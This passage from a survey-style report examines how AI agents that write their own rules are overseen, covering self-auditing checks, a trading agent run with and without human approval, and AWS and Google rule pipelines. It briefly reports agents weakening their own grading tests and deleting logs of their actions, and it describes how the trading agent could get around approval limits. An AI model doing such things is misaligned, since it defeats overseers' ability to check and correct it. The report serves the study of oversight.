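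*SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, also supports testing against real outcomes. It cites a benchmark in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 1.3 points on average. These skills worked better where a program could verify the result.

Replay has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) let a model propose changes to the software around a coding agent. One change raised the limit on the agent's steps from 12 to 18. The agent then did better on the 12 tasks the model had learned from, but the gate rejected the change because the agent did worse on a validation set and used too many tokens. On 40 new tasks, the gated version solved 16 and an ungated version solved 17, but the gated version used about a tenth of the tokens. Building the gated version took 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the ungated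 one.

Shah and Kathrotia say that the part of the system that changes itself must never control its own permissions, tests or logs. They found reports of agents that weakened the tests used to grade them and deleted records of their own actions.

Checks before admission will miss some bad entries, so the store needs checks afterwards too. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a system that audits each new skill, records the outcome whenever an agent uses it, and retires it after two harmful uses. This works only if the harm is detected. A check that wrongly blocks people from reading log files might never count as harmful, because the system would treat the block as a prevented attack.

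### Whether the auditor shares the writer's blind spots

The main objection to EVOLVE is that its auditor is also a language model. In each experiment the same model wrote, merged, audited and repaired the checks, with a different prompt for each job, though Yang and colleagues call the audit independent.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why a review is less useful when the writer and reviewer overlook the same flaws. If each overlooks 20% of flaws independently, only 4% get past both. If they overlook the same 20%, the review adds nothing. Models from the same family have similar training, so their figure probably lies between 4% and 20%. The paper also argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. EVOLVE's auditor is given the user's request but no written policy on what the agent may do.

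The inspection by security researchers partly answers the objection. The model found 74 of 86 flawed checks that it had written despite a prompt warning it about exactly those flaws. A model can evidently find a mistake when its only job is to look for it, even if it made that mistake while doing another task.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a test on 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% alone and 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts without running them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% with or without reviewing its own drafts.

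This evidence is strongest for the flaws listed in the auditor's prompt. The prompt also asks whether the logic is correct, but a model that treats "check" plus a .log file as suspicious when it writes a rule may well do the same when it audits the rule. In another test, Yang and colleagues compared the auditor's decisions, including its final decisions about agents' actions, with those of four human experts on 450 cases and found 80% to 83% agreement.

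Evidence is mixed on whether using a different model as the auditor helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and its single author had to exclude some earlier data of uncertain origin.

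Xiang and colleagues found that having a different model review the work can also make results worse. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score from 71.6% to 89.7%, a larger gain than GPT-5.5 got from reviewing its own work. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the score fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired 3 failed solutions and broke 13 that had worked.

EVOLVE's auditor also rewrites the code it reviews, and nothing runs the new version before it enters the library. Running each repaired check on the original request and a few hundred ordinary ones would catch many mistakes in the rewrite. It would probably also have exposed the flaw in the log-file check, if someone had labelled the ordinary requests as harmless.

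## A trading agent that revises its own rules, with and without human approval

AllPath is a personal trading agent whose stored rules can buy and sell without anyone's approval, whereas EVOLVE's stored checks only advise the model that makes the decision. Zhang (2026) describes running AllPath from August 2026 in a paper account, where a broker simulates trades at real market prices with no money at stake. Claude models propose changes to the rules, and ordinary code applies them.

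For two and a half weeks Zhang, the operator, approved or rejected every change the agent proposed in its nightly review. For the next five weeks its changes took effect without approval. Zhang knows of no earlier published account of a trading agent that ran both with and without human approval.

### From a price to an order

Each strategy is a text file with four parts: a thesis that explains the investment, a list of rules, an authorization level and a status. The software's example file concerns the chipmaker Nvidia. One rule buys $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Another, a stop-loss, sells everything if the price falls below $170. While the market is open, a program called the sentinel checks the rules of every active strategy against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without using a language model.

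When a rule's condition comes true, its authorization decides what happens:

- **Notify:** the system tells the operator.
- **Confirm:** the system puts an order in a queue, with a snapshot of the price that triggered it, the text of the rule and the intended trade. The operator approves or rejects it on a web page or through a link that works once and expires after 24 hours.
- **Auto:** the system may place the order itself.

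Each rule is also either soft or hard, and the agent has no discretion over hard rules. Only rules that are both auto and hard place orders directly.

Every order, approved or not, must pass a risk gate. This is ordinary code that limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The agent cannot change the limits.

Direct rules are also the only ones that can trade options, so a person approves some share orders but never an option order. The buyer of an option pays a fee, called the premium, for the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a fixed price by a certain date. Options are usually riskier than shares, and Zhang doesn't explain why their orders need no approval. The gate does set two extra limits on option purchases, one on the premium and one on total option holdings as a share of the account.

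### How the agent changes a rule

After the market closes, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day. Software gives it the trades, price changes and full text of the strategies, and it can look up more information in up to 12 rounds. It has no tool for placing orders or approving anything, so it can influence later trading mainly by proposing a new version of a strategy. The operator can discuss a strategy with a separate chat agent, which can also make proposals.

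Code checks each proposal in three ways before it takes effect:

1. The current file must match, byte for byte, the version the agent started from, so an old draft cannot overwrite a newer change.
2. The version number must go up.
3. Only the thesis and the rules may differ.

Because of the third check, the agent cannot move a strategy from confirm to auto or switch off its monitoring. But in the example file, the soft or hard mark is part of the rule, which the agent may rewrite. If the live files work the same way, the agent could give a strategy already on auto new rules that trade directly.

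None of the checks assesses whether a new rule is a good idea. In the human-gated period, the operator judged that after seeing the agent's reasons and a comparison with the current file. In the autonomous period, new rules took effect without anyone having to judge them. The only backstop was a circuit breaker that would have restored human approval if the account fell too far below its peak, but it never tripped.

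### What happened in the two periods

| | Nightly proposals, 11–27 August | Nightly proposals, 28 August–2 October | Chat proposals, 28 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted them | Code, then operator | Code alone | Code, then operator |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Operator rejected | 2 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Code rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer draft replaced them | 0 | 0 | 3 |
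| Time to a decision | Median 8.8 hours | About two minutes | Not reported |

Both nightly proposals that the operator rejected were to buy chip shares near the current price, because the shares had risen and the existing rules would buy only after a fall. The operator thought that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. Both proposals had passed every code check, so in the autonomous period they would have taken effect within minutes. Zhang doesn't report the account's return and says the period was too short to judge it, so it is unclear who was right.

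The 56 autonomous revisions covered 20 strategies. They added 19 rules, removed 11, and edited many others. When the agent changed the prices at which rules would sell to stop a loss, it moved four of these prices closer to the market and five further away, so it did not steadily loosen its own limits.

The operator later used the chat agent to remove 11 of the 19 added rules, a median of eight days after the agent added them. On 31 August, for example, the agent added an exit rule for options to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed all four copies. Only direct rules can trade options, so these rules could presumably have sent orders for eight days without a person approving either the rules or the orders. Zhang describes this as oversight that moved to a later time. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have been reorganizing the strategy.

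These numbers do not show which way of working is safer, and Zhang doesn't claim that they do. The periods came one after the other, in different markets. A second account, which mirrors the operator's real holdings but never sends orders, joined the nightly reviews on 14 September and supplied 24 of the 56 revisions. With only six decisions in the first period, the operator's true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

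The problem of different markets doesn't affect the chat proposals, but they came out of conversations with the same operator who decided whether to approve them. The operator's approval of 53 out of 57 is therefore weak evidence of how many of the agent's own ideas would have passed. A person with real money at stake might also decide differently.

### Which layer caught which error

The agent's first revision fixed an error in the Nvidia strategy, which was meant to stop buying when the position reached a certain share of the account. The strategy gave its target as a decimal, 0.2 for 20%, but its buying rules checked whether the position was below 12, meaning 12%. A position written as a decimal is always below 12, so the limit never stopped a purchase. The agent noticed this during a nightly review and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved. The code checks could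 not have found the error, because the rule was well formed.

Zhang also lists 20 defects in the system itself. An independent reviewer, instructed to try attacks, found 13 before release, and six appeared in live use. The last entry is a design decision to freeze authorization and status. The table shows eight of the defects and the unit error.

| Error | Who or what caught it |
|---|---|
| Position limits in the wrong unit | The agent's nightly review |
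| Four strategies went unmonitored for days | Operator |
| The system recorded orders that had never gone through | Operator |
| A page showed the time of an order as the time of the trade | Operator, after a 17-hour misunderstanding |
| The program for option orders went missing | Code, which kept retrying |
| The price feed sent an invalid number | Code |
| Software could not read a model's analysis | Code, which passed the case to a person |
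| An old draft could have undone a tighter stop-loss | Reviewer, before release |
| The system could have executed one order twice | Reviewer, before release |

The first two errors the operator caught were failures to act. The four unmonitored strategies had the status "draft", which the sentinel ignores, so their stop-losses would not have sold anything however far prices fell. Every page still displayed these strategies normally. AllPath now marks such strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear.

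In the other case, the broker's reply looked like a success but contained no order number, so the system recorded the orders as sent. Each rule fires only once, so five rules were used up on trades that never happened. The operator noticed while reading the trading journal, and the system now treats a missing order number as an error.

The missing program shows a limit of containment. AllPath sold its shares, then took two and a half hours to close the related option position, logging 18 errors before it succeeded. During that time it held half of a position that it was trying to close completely.

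### Approving a rule and approving an act

A person can approve a rule once, before it runs, or approve each order as it arises. AllPath has every combination of the two:

| | Confirm: a person approves each order | Auto and hard: the order goes to the risk gate |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approved the rule change** | Approval of both | Approval of the rule only |
| **Code accepted the rule change** | Approval of the order only | Approval of neither |

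Only 12 share orders went through the queue, and the operator approved 11 of them. All the others came from direct rules, but Zhang doesn't give their number or the total number of stored rules.

Approving each order lets a person check it against current facts, which they could only anticipate when approving the rule. In AllPath's demonstration data, one rule buys $2,000 of shares in the chipmaker AMD when the price falls below $155. The order card shows that the price was $154.62 when the rule fired and has since risen 6.2% to $164.15, so the operator can see that the dip has passed and decline the order.

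But the queue shows only orders that a rule has triggered or the chat agent has proposed. Approving orders one by one could not have revealed the four unmonitored strategies or the five spent rules, because they produced no orders to approve. Approval also delays trades. The agent noted that approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, and that as a result one rule to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038.

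People may also approve too readily. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules in advance for what an AI agent could do. Of their 140 rules, 114 had the agent ask for a decision at the time. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Every action involving private data was unwanted, so a flat ban would have blocked nothing that users wanted, but only 10 of 35 users chose one. For private data, deciding by rule would have worked better than deciding on each action.

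*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or habit and suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Approving AllPath's 12 orders in seven weeks would be unlikely to tire a reviewer, but approving the 250 cancellations a day from the online shop's rule could.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by an investment firm's senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm that leads to orders and each substantial update. The firm must record who made and who approved each change. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also set software limits on the price, value and number of orders.

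These rules still apply when a firm approves each order. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, trading is still algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, size or timing. ESMA also warns that many small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. AllPath is a personal system that uses simulated money, so the law doesn't apply to it. A firm that let its agent make 56 revisions in five weeks without approval would probably be breaking the law.

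### Limits on what a rule can lose

An executed trade effectively can't be undone. The operator can sell shares that a bad rule bought, but only at the current market price, so trading limits have to be in place before the order goes out.

**The type of order.** AllPath only buys options and never opens a position by selling them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, explain why that matters. An option's buyer can lose the premium and no more, but a seller may lose far more than the fee received. Suppose an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It receives $1 per share overall, so it can lose at most

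(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If it leaves out the second option but still receives $1 per share, it can lose

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

Both trades bet that the share price won't fall, and the second looks routine to an approver because it brings in money. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems that let AI agents trade options. Two brokers' products require the customer to approve every order, but an agent can still use them to open a position with unlimited potential losses. Limiting order size doesn't solve this either, because a small order can lead to a large loss. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss of each order and refuse the order if that loss is too high. Four of the 22 systems that can place orders do this.

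**The size and number of orders.** For a rule that only buys, the risk gate sets an upper limit:

most it can lose = maximum order value × maximum trades per day × days until someone notices

Zhang doesn't give AllPath's limits. If they were, for example, $2,000 per trade and five trades a day, a rule could lose at most $80,000 in the eight days the operator typically took to remove one. The actual loss would almost certainly be much smaller, because shares seldom become worthless in a week. The limits need to be in the gate, outside the rule, as the Nvidia strategy's useless position limit shows.

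After an AllPath rule fires, it does nothing more until someone re-arms it by hand, so a faulty rule can't buy again at every check. The European Commission regulation similarly requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

It is unclear how much this limit restricts the agent. The autonomous revisions included 12 changes to a rule's state, the field that shows whether it is armed, and Zhang doesn't say whether any of them re-armed a rule that had fired. The agent could also add a new rule with the same condition the next night. The daily limits in the risk gate would still apply. Letting a rule fire only once also has a drawback, since a stop-loss that the system wrongly records as fired gives no protection until someone notices.

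In 2005 the broker Knight Capital accidentally disabled a safeguard of this kind, and in 2012 the mistake led to a loss of more than $460 million. No AI was involved. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, one of the firm's eight order-sending servers still ran old code that no longer checked whether it had already filled an order. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent out millions of new ones in about 45 minutes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limit.

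Keeping the agent's money in a separate account reliably caps losses only if the agent cannot borrow or sell uncovered options, because losses from either can exceed the balance. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes such an account, which the customer funds for the agent and where each trade requires approval by default.

If the account fell too far, AllPath's circuit breaker would again require approval for the agent's rule changes, but it would not stop trading. Rules the agent had already changed could keep placing orders within the gate's limits until someone paused the strategy.

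## Two systems in which a person approves every rule

During AllPath's first weeks, its operator judged each rule change by reading the agent's reasons and comparing the new file with the old one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud have each built a system that also requires a person to approve every rule, but first tests the rule on other cases. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes the AWS system, which writes rules that recognise attacks on websites. AWS uses it in production. Google's system, Agent Gym, stores corrections to an AI agent's output as rules. So far Google has published a working demonstration but no measured results.

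### From a published flaw to a rule

The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists newly disclosed software flaws, each with a CVE number. AWS wants to recognise web requests that try to exploit these flaws. According to Amazon, an analyst used to study published attack code, write a rule, run it against traffic logs, tune it until it worked well, and send it to another engineer for review. RuleForge automates every step except the review.

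Once a week, software collects attack descriptions written for Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. It ranks them, giving more weight to flaws that attackers already exploit and less to flaws in isolated plugins. A model then writes rules for the highest-ranked ones.

For example, one RuleForge rule detects attempts to exploit a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. The add-on has a page that displays files, and an attacker can make it display any file on the server by putting "../../", which means "go up two folders", into the request. The rule executor tags a request as an attempt to exploit this flaw if the request is for exactly that page and the part of the address after the question mark contains "../../".

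Garg and colleagues care most about avoiding false matches, because a false match would mark an ordinary user as an attacker. The Jira rule should have very few, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to send that request. It may miss some attacks, though. An attacker can encode the slashes, which would get past the rule unless AWS decodes requests first. If a company has installed Jira in a subfolder of its website, the page's address is longer and the rule would not match.

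### Four automatic stages and an engineer

For each flaw, the model writes five candidate rules in parallel, and each candidate can go through up to five rounds of correction. The candidates have to pass these stages:

1. Synthetic tests: a model writes seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
2. Scoring: a model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks and how likely it is to flag harmless requests.
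3. Traffic: software runs the rule on up to five billion recorded requests, and the rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
4. Addresses: software looks up the matched addresses, and more than 70% must belong to known attackers.
5. Review: a security engineer reads the rule as an individual code review and approves it or sends it back.

The synthetic tests are easy to pass. AWS allows two errors in ten because the model sometimes mislabels its own test requests. A rule that flags all ten requests fails with seven right, but one that flags every attack and two of the three harmless requests passes with eight. The later stages have to catch bad rules like this.

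### What the model judge's scores are worth

In the second stage, a model acts as a judge and estimates how likely the rule is to miss some of the attacks described, and how likely it is to look for something that merely tends to accompany the attack instead of the attack itself. Software subtracts each estimate from 1 to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score. A rule needs at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity, which fits AWS's priority of avoiding false matches. If the rule falls short, the judge's reasons go back to the model that writes the rules, which then tries again.

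Garg and colleagues tested the judge on 100 rules, multiplying the two scores to get an overall confidence score. One of the two measures they report is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. The judge's AUROC was 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. With only 100 rules, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.65 to 0.85.

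The other measure, expected calibration error, shows whether a score can be read as a probability. Software sorts the rules into groups with similar scores and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all rules in the group) × |average score − share of the group that is good|

As a made-up example, suppose half the rules score about 0.8 and 60% of them are good, and the other half score about 0.4 and 54% are good. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.17, the same as the judge's actual error. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a rule has an 80% chance of being good. This matters little if AWS only uses the scores to discard the worst rules, but it would matter if an engineer read them as probabilities.

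In this test, a rule counted as "good" if it passed the check on addresses. The figures therefore measure how well the judge predicts the result of a later automatic stage, not an engineer's opinion. The prediction saves AWS from running that stage on bad rules.

Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasons with those of human experts on nine rules, and the reasons matched on six. In one of those, an expert said that a pattern for detecting database attacks was too loose, and the judge's explanation was that it would match any value containing a single quotation mark. The rule could therefore flag a search for the name O'Brien. On the other three rules, the judge was overconfident and missed problems that the experts had found. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that chance alone could produce six matches out of nine.

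They also generated rules for fifty vulnerabilities twice, once with only the synthetic tests and once with the judge as well. With the judge, they got the same number of correct rules, 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. False positives here seem to be whole rules that match the wrong traffic. The paper gives no counts, so false positives could have fallen from 30 to 10 or from three to one. The writing model also received detailed criticism when the judge was used, but otherwise learned only how many tests it had passed. The improvement may therefore come from the filter, the criticism or both.

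### Whether the judge is independent

Amazon emphasises that a separate model judges the rules, but both the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model that wrote the rules were Claude models. Garg and colleagues warn that a judge may favour the output of models from its own family, and suggest using a judge from another family in future. EVOLVE's auditor had the same weakness.

Even so, separating the writing of rules from the judging helped. When AWS asked the writing model to rate its own rules, it always gave a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, so the ratings were useless for telling good rules from bad. The judge did better when asked what might be wrong with a rule than when asked whether it was right, and better with specific questions based on what experts look for than with general ones. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the questions, which a company can improve without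 changing models.

Models can also be poor judges in security because safe things often look dangerous. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that models raised many false alarms on a newer AWS benchmark, which tests whether they can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky. The benchmark covers program code, not rules, but the O'Brien problem is of the same kind.

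### Replay on real traffic

The traffic and address checks are the strongest automatic part of RuleForge because they use real requests instead of examples that a model made up. A rule that matches thousands of addresses is probably too broad, and one that matches fewer than ten leaves too little evidence to judge it. However, a correct rule for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet would fail the lower limit because it would match nothing.

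The address check then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the rule or on a language model. It uses records from MadPot, a network of decoy servers that AWS runs to attract attackers, and from other sources. A rule that matches 500 addresses can still pass if 149 of them are not on any list of attackers. Those 149 may include previously unknown attackers and ordinary users.

The online shop from the earlier example could use this test. Its rule would cancel 250 orders a day, only 50 of them fraudulent. If the shop's bank could provide a list of known fraudsters, at most 20% of the orders the rule matched would come from customers on that list. The rule would therefore fail a test that required 70%, before it cancelled any orders.

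RuleForge runs the traffic and address checks only on rules that don't look at a request's body, the part that carries data such as a completed form. Garg and colleagues consider these rules the most likely to produce false matches. For rules that do look at the body, the engineer has to rely on model-written tests and a model-assigned score.

### What the engineers add

Garg and colleagues don't say how many rules the engineers rejected, or how often approved rules make mistakes on live traffic. The clearest evidence of what people still catch comes from a small trial outside the production system. The researchers gave RuleForge ten vulnerabilities described in ordinary text, such as blog posts and database entries, instead of Nuclei's standard format. It wrote rules for eight and declined the other two. Experts judged four of the eight rules suitable, some only after small changes, and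 four unsuitable. The most common problem was that no rule that inspects web requests could have detected the attack, so the model should have declined those cases too.

That mistake is hard to find with automatic tests because the model writes both the rule and the examples, and one misunderstanding can make both wrong. An engineer who knows how the attack works may notice at once that it never appears in a web request.

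In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge produced 336% more rules than people wrote by hand. Taken literally, that is more than four rules for every handwritten one. AWS keeps the numbers of rules secret to avoid revealing how much it can detect. The comparison also doesn't measure the rules' quality, and the engineers who reviewed RuleForge's rules presumably had less time to write their own.

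### Showing an expert which other cases a rule would hit

In Agent Gym, the person who asks for a rule also approves it. The demonstration system processes invoices. When an expert sees that the agent has mishandled an invoice, they describe the mistake in ordinary language, and a model proposes a rule to correct it.

Suppose the agent rejects a water bill because no signed work order is attached. The expert says that water companies don't issue work orders, and the model proposes a rule that reverses every rejection for a missing work order. The rule would correct the decision on the water bill, but it would also approve a builder's invoice for work that nobody ordered.

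Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues use ordinary code to look for this kind of problem. The code checks that the rule has a valid format and matches the invoice the expert complained about. It then runs the rule on a sample of earlier cases and lists any that also match. If there are unintended matches, the model has to add a condition, such as the supplier's name, a range of amounts or a type of service. After three attempts, the expert sees the rule with a warning about any matches that remain. The expert can ask for changes, which go through the same checks, and nothing takes effect without approval. The model cannot skip any of these steps because code enforces the sequence.

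This might well have saved the shop, because a list of matching orders would have included customers who had only returned things.

Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues write that the loop guarantees that a rule is correct before a person approves it, but it only guarantees the rule's format and its match with one case. They don't give the sample size, so it is unclear how rare a false match the loop could catch. The loop also tends to make rules too narrow. If the agent has wrongly rejected bills from three other water companies, a good rule should match those too. The code can't distinguish useful extra matches from harmful ones, so the model may add the first company's name to the rule, which would exclude all three. The expert might then never learn of them. Showing the expert the matches before narrowing the rule would avoid this.

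Every Agent Gym rule checks its condition without calling a model, but only the simplest rules also produce their results without one, for example by setting a field to a fixed value. Other rules call a model to work out the new values or to finish processing the invoice, so the expert who approves such a rule knows which invoices it will affect but not what the model will write on them.

Agent Gym keeps the agent's original output next to the corrected version, so staff can restore the record if a rule turns out to be wrong. Switching off the one bad rule is usually better than restoring an earlier backup of the rules, which would also remove every good rule added since.

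### What reviewers need to see

An experiment on approving single actions supports the idea of showing people consequences. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that was clear only from the earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send a harmless-looking file to an approved auditor after filling it with data that the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

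| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

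Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as with a short description. A rule is harder to judge than a single action because it also applies to cases that haven't happened yet, and a list of past matches is the nearest substitute for seeing those cases.

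### More vulnerabilities than reviewers

The main practical objection to having a person approve every rule is that there aren't enough people to do it. The National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025. According to Garg and colleagues, there were more than 15 high-severity vulnerabilities for every rule that one AWS team could write by hand. If RuleForge added about four rules for each handwritten one, the total would still cover only about a third of those vulnerabilities. AWS also limited how many vulnerabilities RuleForge processed so that it would not overwhelm the reviewers. While a vulnerability waits for a reviewer, attackers can exploit it without this system detecting them.

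The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat. Many serious flaws don't involve websites, so no rule of this type could detect them, and RuleForge can only use flaws that someone has described in Nuclei's format. Even with unlimited reviewers, AWS would still be far from covering every flaw. It could also review rules for the most dangerous flaws first, and its ranking already puts them in that order.

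Walter (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between Detection and Protection with AI-Assisted Custom Rules*, writes that Akamai, which protects websites, lets a model draft rules but requires the customer to review and activate them. At the email security company Sublime Security, a model called ADÉ writes rules to detect malicious messages and tests them on old mail before a reviewer decides whether to approve them. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, add that a match usually leads to a further check by a person or a model rather than to automatic action, which means a reviewer's mistake does less harm.

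### Whether reviewers stay attentive

The other objection is that people who approve things all day stop looking closely. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, measured this in reviews of code written by AI agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such contributions to public software projects, and who made 11,429 reviews over seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

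Another explanation is that the agents' code got better. All the main agents received updates in that period, and Yu, Jia and their co-authors had no direct measure of quality. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better, so the drop in comments fits either explanation. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, which rules out a general loosening of standards but doesn't rule out an improvement in the agents. Reviewers still approved fewer than half of the contributions at the end of the period, so they were not approving everything automatically.

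The evidence for fatigue is therefore suggestive. It also comes from code review, and a two-line detection rule is much less work to review, though it is also easier to approve without reading carefully.

### Fewer reviews, each with more at stake

The best reply to both objections is that automatic checks remove most bad rules before anyone reads them. Suppose that without the judge, 30 good rules and 30 bad ones would reach the engineers. If the judge removes 67% of the bad ones and keeps all the good ones, as in the test on fifty vulnerabilities, the engineers read 40 rules, 10 of them bad. Engineers who catch 70% of bad rules would let nine through without the judge and three with it.

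If the engineers also become less careful because most rules now look fine, and catch only half of the bad ones, five get through, which is still fewer than nine. Their catch rate would have to fall to 10% before the filter stopped helping. The real margin is probably smaller, because the remaining bad rules are the ones the judge wrongly accepted, and engineers will wrongly accept some of them for the same reason.

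Seeing fewer prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, users who wrote rules in advance answered 10.9 prompts on average, and about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. Users who were asked to approve every action answered 18.0 prompts, and about 40% went through. Most of the rules only postponed the decision, and they gave the user no new evidence. By contrast, RuleForge's filters discard bad rules and can give the engineer a record of which real traffic a rule matched.

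A company can also save attention by not sending reviewers rules that add nothing. Bertiger and colleagues score each rule with the formula

score = ½ × (malicious messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged + malicious messages that no other rule flagged ÷ all messages flagged)

A rule that flags 100 messages, 90 of them malicious, scores 0.6 if 30 of the 90 were missed by every other rule, and 0.45 if other rules caught all 90. The score is used to compare ADÉ's rules with those of human experts, but it could also be used to decide which rules are worth a person's time.

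Yu, Jia and their co-authors suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals from one person, and showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects. A company could also occasionally add a rule with a known fault to the queue and withdraw it before release if someone approves it. The share of these rules that reviewers caught would show how well they detect faults. Garg and colleagues give no such figure for RuleForge.

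## Three systems that replace approval of every rule with other checks

The number of available reviewers limits how many rules RuleForge can put into use. In three other systems, a person does not have to approve every rule. A classifier for chemical reactions tests its rules on a huge collection of past reactions. A document system called SAGE lets a model approve most rules, and auditors at a Chinese parcel carrier check the decisions its rules produce.

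### Testing rules on 665,901 reactions

Chemists sort reactions into named classes so that planning software can look up ways to make a molecule. Experts have traditionally written the rules that recognise each class. *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (Armstrong, Dobbelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Swiss university EPFL in which Google's Gemini models write these rules for reactions from US patents.

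The first step is to label the reactions. Software groups reactions in which the same bonds change, and the models look at up to five from each group and give the whole group one label. When no existing class fits, one model proposes a new class and another merges overlapping proposals. The list grew from 68 classes to 14,073 without human curation, although an appendix gives the starting number as about 2,000. If the models give two classes the same code, the system marks the affected reactions for people to sort out later.

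A model then writes patterns that describe how the atoms and bonds change. A pattern matches a reaction if applying it to the starting materials gives the product recorded in the patent. The patterns are executable rules, and software tests them in four steps:

1. Draft: the model writes patterns for a class from 80% of its reactions. Together they must reproduce more than half of the worked examples, or the model tries again, up to three times.
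2. Search for false matches: software runs each pattern on the training reactions of every other class, except broader and narrower versions of its own.
3. Correction: the model sees up to 20 false matches and up to ten correct ones, and narrows the pattern. If the new version loses more than a fifth of the original's correct matches, software restores the original. This can happen three times.
4. Ordering: the classifier returns the first class whose pattern matches, so the order matters. Software ran all 4,964 patterns on 665,675 reactions, about 3.3 billion tests, and chose an order that removed 95.8% of the false matches.

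This replay is large enough that a pattern wrongly matching one reaction in 100,000 would produce about five false matches in the training reactions.

Armstrong and colleagues ran two tests of the classifier on reactions they had held back. Common reactions dominated one test, and each kind of bond change counted equally in the other.

| Method | Common reactions dominate (127,282) | Every kind counts equally (17,097) |
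|---|---|---|
| Model-written patterns in the chosen order | 85.9% correct | 75.0% correct |
| The same patterns in random order | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| Neural network and 44,449 exact templates | 97.9% | 94.1% |

The highest scores come from a version in which a small neural network predicts the class, and software then tries exact templates that an older program had extracted from the patents. The language models supplied only the class labels for this version. The patterns they wrote were right 85.9% of the time, or 90.1% excluding reactions that no pattern matched.

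The chosen order may look slightly better than it is, because the software seems to have used the test reactions to pick it. The test reactions also involve bond changes that appear in the training data. On 9,296 reactions from academic papers published since 2025, the patterns matched only 68.3%, and the classifier left the rest unlabelled for the language models to handle.

### Errors that the corpus cannot reveal

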